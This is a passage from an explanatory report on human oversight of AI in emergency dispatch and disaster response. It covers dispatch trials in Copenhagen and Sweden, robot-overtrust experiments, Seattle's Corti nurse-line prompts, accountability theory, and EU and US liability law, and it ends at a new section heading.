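If everything else stays the same, the result reverses when she overturns fewer than about 1.6% of correct recommendations, corrects more than 76% of the errors, or supervises an AI that errs more than about 12% of the time. Because the AI's error rate matters, a supervisor who was useful when the software made 200 errors becomes harmful once the vendor reduces them to 50, even though she works exactly as before. An agency therefore can't assume that a review procedure that worked for one version of the software will work for the next.

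The calculation counts every error equally, which is rarely right in an emergency. The supervisor in the original example would reduce total harm if the errors she removes were, on average, more than about 2.5 times as harmful as the ones she adds. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes a model that classified urgency more accurately than call-centre specialists (60.8% compared with 47.6%). The model exaggerated urgency in fewer cases than the specialists did, but underestimated it in more (8.1% compared with 6.7%). An agency that looked only at accuracy would miss these additional underestimates, which could leave urgent patients waiting.

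### The cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's ambulance service tested in 2018 and 2019 whether dispatchers would benefit from software that detected cardiac arrest better than they did. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) describe the randomised trial in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. A model analysed emergency calls, recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second and generated an alert when the probability passed a threshold. A random number then determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

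Of the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests analysed, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest in both groups. They gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, which was also not a significant difference. Yet across all the calls the model processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%.

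The dispatchers had a good reason to hesitate, because more than four in five alerts were false. Their hesitation still looks like disuse, and Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they did not comply with the alerts. If they had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised the 54 arrests they missed in the two groups. They would also have sent a full emergency response to another 1,519 calls, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have increased emergency dispatches by only 2.7%, so it might have been worthwhile. Managers should decide this when they set the threshold, because a dispatcher can't work it out while talking to a frightened caller.

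The alert also had little room to help, because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers without the alert recognised 90.5% of those. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. The trial doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

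Lee and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial. Most of the others used old records to develop a model, and none of those tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Two studies used large language models as their main model, but only in simulated calls or written scenarios.

The second trial took place at two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. A model calculated each patient's risk from the nurses' notes and the callers' answers. In a random half of the situations, the dispatcher saw a mark next to the patient with the highest calculated risk, red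 if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was lower. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding which patient should get the ambulance. A choice counted as correct if that patient had the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, when staff first measured them.

Dispatchers chose the right patient in 68.3% of 660 situations with the model's advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The typical time from opening the comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

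Dispatchers followed the model in 80.9% of the situations in which they saw its advice. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time. They overrode it about 126 times, which resulted in roughly 26 fewer correct choices than if they had always followed it. This is the same problem as in the supervisor example, though here dispatchers with the model still did better than dispatchers alone.

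The main result is fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed they used to fill in missing vital signs could make it insignificant. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis, and they calculated how much the overrides worsened decisions only after the trial. Some overrides that count as errors may have been sound, because vital signs don't capture everything a nurse hears on the phone. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

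Still, the trial weakens the impression from Copenhagen that dispatchers won't use such advice. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons because dispatchers ran a new comparison on the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the advice had originally been withheld, and the researchers suspect that dispatchers tried again hoping to see it.

The type of decision may explain much of the difference between the trials. In Sweden, one of the patients would get the ambulance anyway, so following the model required no extra vehicle, and the dispatcher had time to talk to a nurse. In Copenhagen, accepting a false alert meant sending an ambulance and a doctor to someone who didn't need them.

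Neither trial tested the out-of-the-loop problem directly, because dispatchers kept making the decisions themselves. The Swedish researchers did check whether dispatchers' accuracy without advice changed over the study, and it didn't. They were looking for signs that dispatchers had learned from the model, but the check would probably also have revealed a marked loss of skill. The result offers little reassurance about heavier use, because the two centres together displayed the model's advice less than once a day on average.

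### Following a faulty robot through smoke

People can also be far too willing to follow a machine. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and it performed badly for half of them. The researchers then simulated a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm, and all 26 followed the robot's directions out.

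Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes went into the wrong room and drove in circles before finding the right one. When participants opened the door to a smoke-filled corridor, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

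The project involved 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and at most 16 took part in the smaller follow-up experiments. In some of these, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main experiment is weaker evidence of dangerous trust than it first appears, because the robot was pointing to an exit and following it was not necessarily a mistake. Surprisingly, the robot's earlier performance made no difference. The blocked room is a clearer case, but it involved only a few people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have realised they were in no real danger, or followed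 the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Students may also trust technology more than other people do.

In the same group's earlier virtual experiments, people did not follow a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may be more willing to hand over responsibility when they feel in danger. That would be a problem for emergency services, but the virtual and physical experiments also differed in other ways. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from this line of research, acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

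The participants were also members of the public with no emergency training, so the results apply more to evacuees than to fire crews. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns of another risk, that people may wait for a robot to appear before they start to leave. A building with such robots could then empty more slowly even if the robots never give wrong directions.

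### The Cranfield study

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cranfield University, reports that its system was right 88% of the time and human operators 63.34%. The gap is about 25 percentage points, which makes the system 38.93% more accurate in relative terms. This result appears to suggest that disaster management would be better off without the human.

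The system has two kinds of agent. "Enabler" agents are classifiers that look at a picture, sometimes with accompanying text, and give a confidence score for each possible answer. A "Decision Maker" agent receives these scores and chooses an answer. It learned to do so by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many choices and adjusts to the rewards and penalties that follow. Each scenario has five levels:

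1. Is this social media post informative about a disaster?
2. Does the post concern affected people, damaged infrastructure, rescue and volunteering, or other relevant information?
3. Does the post show severe damage, or little or none?
4. Does this satellite image show major damage or no damage?
5. Does this drone image show a destroyed building or an undamaged one?

A correct answer earns one point and leads to the next level, while a wrong answer loses five points and ends the system's attempt. At each level the Decision Maker can also ask for a different item up to five times, and each request deducts one point.

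The human operators were 61 people who completed a web survey: 12 "stakeholders" from rescue or relief operations, 19 disaster victims and 30 volunteers. Dcruz and colleagues recruited them through social media and personal contacts. They saw the posts and pictures but not the classifiers' scores. Dcruz and colleagues justify this by saying that real decision-makers often lack advanced analytical tools. The stakeholders were right 65.22% of the time, about the same as the victims.

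The comparison can show that the system matched the labels in these datasets more often than these participants did. Part of its advantage probably came from how the researchers defined the labels. The researchers counted minor damage as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images. The classifiers learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while the participants had a short tutorial.

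The study also doesn't measure how well anyone manages a disaster. The software draws each item at random, so the five levels don't follow one incident, and nobody has to decide where to send a boat or whether to evacuate a street. High average accuracy can hide poor performance on an important category. The second-level classifier recognised only 51% of the posts about affected people, a category that includes the injured and the missing.

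The study didn't test people working with the classifiers' scores, which is the comparison an agency most needs. The highest-scoring answer was right 82.01% of the time, so the classifiers account for most of the system's lead over the participants. People who saw the scores might have matched the full system, or they might have overridden good advice as the Swedish dispatchers did, so the study can't show whether removing the person would help.

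Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Dcruz and colleagues report that the system scored the maximum of five points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios but averaged 1.4. Even if all the other scenarios had scored the stated minimum of minus five, the average would have been about 4.6. They also claim 60.94% greater stability because the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.3841 to 0.15. The first figure is exactly the standard deviation of answers scored as right or wrong when 82.01% are right. At 88% it would be about 0.32, so the second figure appears to come from averaged scores, and the two aren't comparable.

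### How much evidence comes from real disasters

In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) systematically reviewed 51 studies of people and AI making decisions in disasters. They don't count how many involved real operations, but their descriptions suggest that few did. Many of the studies present prototypes, run simulations or report accuracy on stored data. Some are purely conceptual, although the review's selection criteria called for practical applications or empirical evaluation. One paper on emergency logistics, for example, proposes how AI could forecast demand and manage supplies but gives no performance results.

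The clearest example from a real disaster is AIDR, a platform that sorts social media posts. People label a small share of the posts, and the software learns from those labels as the crisis develops. Domfeh and Dancy report an AUC of 80% for its use after an earthquake in Pakistan, meaning it would rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one about 80% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether responders trusted the results too much or too little, or whether they helped anyone sooner.

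Other results are further from real operations than they sound. In simulated disasters, a drone-based command platform reduced decision delays by 25% and made search and rescue 40% more efficient. People in a simulation know that nobody will die if they follow bad advice, and the researchers know the right answer in advance. Domfeh and Dancy call for more deployments in real disasters and for studies that follow users over time.

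The evidence on reliance is therefore strongest for routine medical dispatch, but even there it comes mainly from two trials of advisory software. Nobody appears to have measured either rate in the supervisor calculation for agents that act on their own in a large disaster.

### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Designers often hope that explanations will help people tell good advice from bad. If a dispatcher could see that the model ranked a patient low because it had missed the word "breathless", she would know to override it. But an explanation can simply make advice more persuasive. Domfeh and Dancy describe a study of safety-critical tasks in which explanations increased users' confidence but sometimes misled them. They add that researchers don't yet fully understand how well explanations work for people under stress.

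A persuasive explanation could appear to succeed without making people better at recognising errors. Suppose it made the supervisor in the original example half as likely to intervene, whether the AI was right or wrong. She would remove 7.5 errors and add 19, leaving 61.5 instead of 73, which is still more than the 50 the AI would make without her. A fair test of explanations has to report both how often people intervene when the AI is wrong and how often they intervene when it is right.

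The Copenhagen trial can't settle the matter because its alert came without an explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. In Sweden, dispatchers could click on the model's mark for more information, but the trial didn't compare dispatchers with and without this option.

The Swedish dispatch trial tested confidence scores directly, with disappointing results. The patient the model marked was the right choice in 78.5% of red (high-confidence) cases and 67.4% of orange (lower-confidence) ones. Yet dispatchers followed the model almost equally often, in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones, a difference that was not significant. Spangler and colleagues also calculated that if the model had decided the red cases and the dispatchers the orange ones, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost as good as following the model every time.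 Nearly all the accuracy that dispatchers lost by overriding the model was therefore in high-confidence cases.

Giving people more time when an AI system is less confident may work better than only displaying its confidence. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. When the experimenters then allowed more time for less confident predictions and provided explanations, people's decisions became more accurate. Since reviewers' time is limited, a dispatch centre would do well to reserve extra time for low-confidence recommendations.

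All of this depends on the software reporting lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. None of the 11 model-development studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed checked whether predicted probabilities matched what happened. A system can also be badly wrong without indicating any uncertainty, as Japan's earthquake warning system was in October 2026.

Training is the remedy people recommend most readily, but it is also the least tested. Blomberg and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have taught dispatchers more about the model. Lee and colleagues call for training and safeguards against automation bias, but they report no trial of either. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the Swedish dispatchers became no more likely to follow the model over almost four years. A warning may not be enough either. In the staged fire, people followed the robot even though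 they had watched it fail minutes earlier.

Practice with feedback seems more promising, because dispatchers seldom learn what happened to a patient after the call. A centre could use old calls with known outcomes, let staff decide with the software's advice, and then tell them which patient was sicker. The centre would also learn how often staff catch errors and how often they overturn good advice. It would need to choose the calls carefully, though. If half the recommendations in the exercise were wrong, staff might learn to distrust software that is right 95% of the time and overturn even more of its correct recommendations at work.

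## Who answers for an AI teammate's decisions

Even with well-trained staff and a good model, some patients will be harmed after a wrong recommendation, and their families will want an explanation. If the agency hasn't decided in advance who must give it, the blame will probably fall on whoever was using the system.

### Accountability as a relation

In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body that can question and judge the actor, who may then face consequences. Anyone who calls a system accountable should therefore be able to say who explains what to whom, which standard applies and what consequences may follow.

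Suppose software advises that a woman with stomach pain can wait, the dispatcher agrees, and the woman dies of a ruptured artery. The dispatcher has to tell her supervisor whether she followed the protocol. The centre's director has to explain to the county council why the centre bought the software and how it tested it. The vendor has to tell the centre whether the product performed as promised in the contract. A court may also ask whether anyone failed to take reasonable care. The dispatcher might be able to account fully for her decision even if the director cannot account for the purchase or the testing.

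Accountability fails if any part of this relation is missing. If a council can question a vendor but not penalise it, the vendor has little reason to change. A supervisor who fires a dispatcher without asking what was on her screen imposes a consequence but doesn't learn what led to her decision.

### The person nearest the machine

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish describes how a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame when the wider system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

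One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts gave those mistakes far more weight than the design and training that made them likely.

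Longo describes how blame passes from one group to another. Designers can say that they built only an early framework, testers that the system met its requirements, and managers that they relied on expert advice. The operator, whose name is in the log, has fewer people to blame.

The operator doesn't always take all the blame. After Hawaii's false missile alert, the state fired the officer who sent it, but the head of the officer's agency also resigned. Elish studied only a few cases, so she can't establish how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

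Ben Green takes the argument further in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), which reviews 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the requirement makes bad software easier to adopt. An agency can justify buying a doubtful product by saying that a person will catch its errors, and when an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can both blame that person.

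Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. A democratic body would then review the agency's justification.

The Swedish dispatch trial only partly supports Green's first point, since overriding the model reduced accuracy but dispatchers still seemed to do better with its advice than without it. An agency can also measure whether its own supervisors remove more errors than they add, which makes his demand for evidence easier to accept than a general verdict against human oversight. Even short-staffed centres may have time for a review, since San Diego spent six months testing its phone agent and could have held public hearings in the same period.

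### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's fire department cited human oversight in 2026, when it had to explain the software that had been prompting its dispatchers for more than two years. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), an article in The Seattle Times, reports that the department agreed in 2019 to share 911 calls with Corti, a Danish company, to train its software. At first the department used the AI only to check completed calls, because staff had time to review very few.

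That same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department in a memo about equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The officer wrote that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department had not addressed the warning when it began using AI on live calls. The memo is not evidence that the software is biased, but the department can't rule out bias if it never did the equity reviews that the memo apparently recommended.

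The live prompts began in December 2023. Corti's software monitors every medical 911 call. When it classifies a call as minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to nurses at a call centre in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, manages this nurse line.

A transfer to the nurse line matters because the city's usual standards for ambulance response times don't apply there. In 2022 a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer, never received care, and died in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026, FireRescue1 reports. The live prompts didn't exist in 2022, so they can't have caused her transfer, but they now send more people into the same queue.

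The fire department confirmed the live use in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper started asking about it. Several people and organisations had owed an account by then:

| Who owed an account | To whom | About what | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire department | Callers | That software was analysing their calls and could prompt a transfer | No notice |
| Fire department | Council and public | Why it put AI on live calls, and with what results | Confirmation after press questions, but no measures of patient outcomes |
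| Fire department | The city's technology officials | What it did about the 2019 warning | Apparently no equity review |
| Corti | Fire department | How well the prompts work | A claim of 50% more transfers, which the department corrected to 32% |
| AMR | City | How long transferred callers wait | No figures, since the city leaves the tracking to AMR |

A Seattle ordinance requires a public review of certain surveillance technologies, and the department had not put the call software through one. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he couldn't see how the software could avoid a review. The department did begin such a review in July 2026, when it wanted to fly drones over emergencies. It submitted a draft impact report, scheduled four information sessions and invited comments, according to City of Seattle's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology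 for fire medical and rescue responses* (2026).

The department describes its approach to AI on live calls as conservative. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" over each call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise says that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's own protocols. Letting dispatchers ignore prompts without penalty is a safeguard, since those under pressure to agree would soon stop judging for themselves. But these answers concern individual calls and don't explain why the department adopted the prompts or how it knows they work.

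The little evidence available is not encouraging. The department introduced the prompts to help dispatchers identify nurse-line calls more consistently. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, said in 2025 that this had not happened, though he also said the department had validated the system and should extend it to more serious calls. So the documented effect is that more callers went to the nurse line. That could be good if their problems were minor and ambulances reached sicker people sooner, but nobody outside AMR can check because the city doesn't track what happens to the callers.

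Council members pursued this in September 2026. Harold Scoggins, speaking for the fire department, said that tracking those waits was "up to AMR" because the calls were "now out of our system". Bob Kettle replied that residents still want to know whether a response is coming, and when. Another member, Rob Saka, insisted that humans "remain in the loop, end to end", according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). But dispatchers had been in the loop since the first prompt, so Saka's condition would not have led to a public review, an equity study or a record of waiting times, which is very close to what Green warned about.

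The department has promised to be open about its use of AI from now on, and the mayor's office is writing rules for the whole city. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI tools, reports that UW Medicine is evaluating the system and that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027. University researchers and civil rights experts want the city to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete. A suspension seems reasonable because dispatchers sorted these calls without prompts until the end of 2023, although ambulances might be busier in the meantime.

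### Who can switch the agent off

Beekman names no one whose job was to answer for the prompts as a whole. The software, the dispatch protocol and the nurse line had different managers in different organisations. A named owner addresses this problem, which is why Nelson Lim of RAND asks for one person rather than a committee.

An agent's owner needs the power to suspend it, or she can only answer for its mistakes after they happen. Her appointment has little practical effect if she has no time to look at errors, no access to the vendor's data or no authority to act without a meeting. A simple check is to ask her to switch the agent off during a quiet hour and see how long it takes. In an emergency management office with one employee, that employee is the owner, and the title adds nothing unless someone else takes over part of her job.

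An agency also needs written decision rights, which state who may turn on a new function, change a threshold, overrule a recommendation or sign the next contract. Without them, everyone may assume a decision belongs to someone else. In Longo's chart of responsibilities for drone swarms, engineers answer for how faithfully the interface communicates uncertainty, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for the objectives and the acceptable risk, and managers for training and procedures. The chart follows the principle that people should be responsible only for what they have the ability and authority to do.

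Such a chart fails when it doesn't match how the agency actually works. It may give an operator the right to overrule the software even though her workload leaves her no time to read its recommendations. It also misses tools the agency doesn't know about, such as the personal chatbot accounts that Greenberg and Anderson heard of.

### Humans as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) proposes a more demanding idea of ownership, in which people who work with autonomous and opaque systems think of themselves as handlers, like the handler of a military dog. A dog is also opaque and can disobey, but its handler knows roughly what will upset it, decides when to take off the muzzle and answers for what it does next.

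Wood follows the handler through the life of a system:

1. She takes part in its training, sees which mistakes it makes and tries to trick it into making more.
2. Before each use she decides whether the conditions are safe, and she can refuse an order to deploy it.
3. Afterwards she works with the technicians to find out what went wrong.
4. She has a say in how they retrain or reprogram the system.

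He thinks this closes the responsibility gap, because a known person has accepted the job of anticipating the system's errors. He also thinks familiarity matters more than transparency. A pilot may sense that something is wrong with an aircraft before she can explain why, and a dog's owner may trust the dog more than an animal psychologist would.

Wood lists several limits to the analogy. An error in networked software can spread to many machines at once, whereas a frightened dog's mistake is limited to that dog. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software fails because of bad data or programming errors, so the warning signs differ. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

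Emergency services would face further problems. A centre usually buys a phone agent already trained by the vendor, but Wood himself says that nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to listen. An update can also change the agent overnight, as if the handler had come to work and found a different dog. And one handler can't accompany a hundred calls at once.

Wood's confidence in well-honed "gut feelings" also needs testing. The Swedish dispatchers apparently developed no such feeling for when to trust their model, although they used it only occasionally. Someone who spent months trying to break a system might do much better, but Wood only sketches the idea, drawing mainly on defence, and reports no trial.

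The proposal could also create a moral crumple zone. If a centre appoints a handler, gives her no part in the training and no right to refuse, and then blames her for the agent's mistakes, it has adopted Wood's vocabulary without meeting his conditions. The right to refuse is probably the best test, because a handler who can't stop the agent from acting shouldn't answer for its mistakes.

### Records of what people knew at the time

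After a patient dies, the warning signs look obvious and people remember their decisions differently. A reviewer therefore needs good records of what information the agent had, which version was running, what it recommended, what the operator's screen displayed and what else the operator knew.

Climate RADAR, a disaster warning system, keeps part of such a record. Geunsik Lim's *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes how the system combines data on weather, water, social conditions and vulnerable residents into a risk score. A language model then writes recommendations for residents, volunteers and municipal staff. When the system is too uncertain, or a mistake could do too much harm, it passes the decision to an operator with the evidence. Citywide sirens and shelter openings always need an operator's approval, and the system logs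 the reasons.

In interviews, municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the pilot logged each recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Geunsik Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, whose average rating was 4.4 out of 5.

The figure is hard to interpret because he doesn't report how many staff gave ratings or what they thought before the logging began. He also reports a trust score of 4.41 for the whole system, compared with 3.38 for the baseline, in a study of 52 users, and the 4.41 may be the same measurement as the staff figure. He doesn't compare the system with and without its logs. The staff had asked about responsibility, not trust. A log can show that version 12 recommended the wrong shelter, but someone still has to decide who should have caught the error.

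Records do little for accountability when they capture only what is easy to store. A list of approvals mostly shows that the operator clicked. More recording isn't always better, though. Some researchers want to use fatigue sensors to adjust an operator's workload, but Longo warns that employers could use them to rank or discipline staff. There would then be data on the operator's body without a clear record of the software's reasoning.

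Protecting patients' privacy can conflict with keeping records for review. Seattle's crews are testing a different Corti product that transcribes conversations with patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) promises that Corti's copy of the data will be deleted once processing is complete. If a wrong drug name ends up in a patient's file, a reviewer may then have no transcript to compare it with.

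### Incident reports and after-action reviews

Some errors recur because each person who sees one thinks it is a fluke, and incident reports help address them. When Craighead County's phone agent misdirected crash callers, the dispatchers could report the problem to administrators. Reports should include near misses, because a centre that waits for a death before reporting a problem will learn slowly.

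Reports achieve little when staff file them and nothing changes, and they can also identify the wrong cause. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the software contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. But the death in the case Beekman describes followed a call in 2022, more than a year before the live prompts began. The page warns readers not to treat the information as the OECD's official view, but a hurried reader would still conclude that AI had killed someone. Such an entry also lets the department correct an easy error while leaving harder questions about waiting times unanswered. A useful report separates what the software did from the evidence that it affected the outcome.

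After-action reviews look at the whole response. Longo wants them to separate three kinds of failure (overload, violation and reasonable disagreement), which call for different remedies. If a dispatcher misreads a nurse-line prompt because she has three calls in progress, the centre should change the staffing or the timing of the prompts. If she accepts every prompt unread so that she can look at her phone, discipline may be fair. If she rejects a prompt and sends an ambulance because she thinks the protocol is wrong about elderly people who live alone, the centre should reconsider the protocol, even if the ambulance is then late for somebody else.

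This is much fairer than asking only whether she followed the rules. But all three categories describe the operator, so reviewers who started with them would look for the cause in the operator, which Elish warns against. They should first ask whether the software, its settings or the contract made the bad outcome likely. Longo's other recommendations allow for this, since he wants records good enough to tell software failures from procedural ones.

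A thorough review can also have no effect if nobody is responsible for its recommendations. The warning about Seattle's software existed for about four years before the first live prompt. Someone should have been required to reply to it in writing by a set date.

### An explanation for the people affected

Callers and families are also a forum, though usually the weakest one. The law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman that anyone wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Without that explanation, an agency can satisfy its own managers while telling the patient nothing.

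A telecommunicator can't explain a model to a man who is struggling to breathe, and he can't choose another emergency service if he objects, so asking for his consent during the call would mean little. The agency can publish what its software does in advance and, after a call, tell the people affected what part the software played. Some callers will need an interpreter or an advocate to help them challenge what they are told. They also need someone with the power to put things right. Longo uses the term "transparency fallacy" for explanations that come without a reviewer or a remedy.

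Seattle's transcription pilot goes further towards this than the live prompts did. Crews tell patients about the software before starting it, and leave it off if the patient objects. The stakes are lower, though, and the crew is standing in front of the patient.

The city has followed its process and published the result, but its suggested notice to patients contradicts the assessment it appears in. The notice says that none of their information will be "stored or accessed outside of where your official medical record exists". The assessment says that the app stores and processes the data in Corti's cloud, and that the medical record is in a separate system. Asked for metrics on the form, the department names none and says that it and Corti will work together on any analysis.

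### European law

The European Union's AI Act would turn much of this into legal duties. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, fire or medical responders or set their priorities, or to triage emergency patients. This list is narrower than Geunsik Lim's description of the category as covering disaster-related decision systems in general, and a system that only warns residents about floods may fall outside it. The Act also exempts some software that performs a narrow or preparatory task without materially influencing decisions. A transcriber might qualify for this exemption, but prompts like Seattle's almost certainly would not, because they are meant to influence decisions.

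Vendors of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and design for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An agency that uses the system has to:

- give the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents
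- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, if it is a public body
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Someone whom such a decision significantly harms can also ask the agency to explain the system's role in it.

Under EU rules due to take effect in December 2027, a fire department in Seattle's position would have to tell callers about the prompts and assess the risk of discrimination before the first prompt. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026.

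Even then, the agencies that matter most here may face no penalty, because each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. The Act only partly addresses Green's concern, since it requires overseers to be capable and have real authority but doesn't expressly require an agency to show that they reduce errors. Geunsik Lim's compliance table lists escalation to a human, change logs and explanations for users under transparency and human oversight. A vendor could supply all of these to a centre whose operators catch none of the AI's errors.

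The AI Act regulates conduct, but compensation depends on other laws. The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

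Under one provision, which bears directly on the moral crumple zone, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. If defective software hid a critical patient and a tired dispatcher then failed to notice, the vendor can't reduce the family's claim by blaming her.

Proving a defect may still be hard. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and they aren't entitled to expect a triage model to be right every time. A family might have to show that the model failed unusually often for patients like theirs. In many member states, manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product, which is close to the situation Matthias worried about. The directive leaves an agency's liability for choosing or supervising a product badly to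 national law. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have eased some claims based on fault.

### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act for emergency dispatch, so the duty to give a public account comes mostly from state and local rules such as Seattle's ordinance. People seeking compensation often cannot sue for ordinary negligence, because many states allow lawsuits against 911 centres and their staff only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Courts in many states also apply the public duty doctrine, under which a city owes its duty to provide emergency services to the public at large and not to any one caller.

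Federal law extends these protections to wireless and internet calls, giving 911 centres at least the same immunity as state law gives them for traditional calls. It mentions their vendors as well as their employees. Whether that helps a company whose AI agent misjudges a call probably depends on the state's immunity rules and on how courts classify what the agent does. Legislators wrote most of these rules with telephone equipment and human call-takers in mind.

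The protection has limits. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a couple had called 911 about a heart attack and waited while crews went to the wrong building. Washington's Supreme Court held that the public duty doctrine did not block their claim, because the city had to use reasonable care once it had undertaken to respond. If a prompt wrongly diverted a caller, the caller might use the same reasoning, although the city could answer that transferring the call to nurses was a reasonable response.

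There are good reasons for some immunity. Telecommunicators make hurried decisions on poor information, and a centre that feared a lawsuit over every call might send an ambulance to all of them and leave none for the next cardiac arrest. Those reasons are much weaker for a vendor that had months to test its product, or for managers who had four years to answer a memo. Lawsuits also don't reliably produce an explanation, since an estate can receive a settlement without any public finding about what went wrong. A state could keep the immunity for individual call-takers and make an agency's protection depend on disclosing its AI, keeping usable logs and reporting incidents, so that the agency would have to give a family an explanation even if it owed them no damages.

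## How much authority to delegate to an AI agent

An emergency agency can explain an AI agent's decisions more easily if it settles beforehand which decisions the agent may make. An agent's delegated authority is defined by the actions it may take without asking, the limits on those actions, and who authorized them. Engineers have worked since the 1970s on the related problem of describing how much of a job a machine does.

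### Levels of automation

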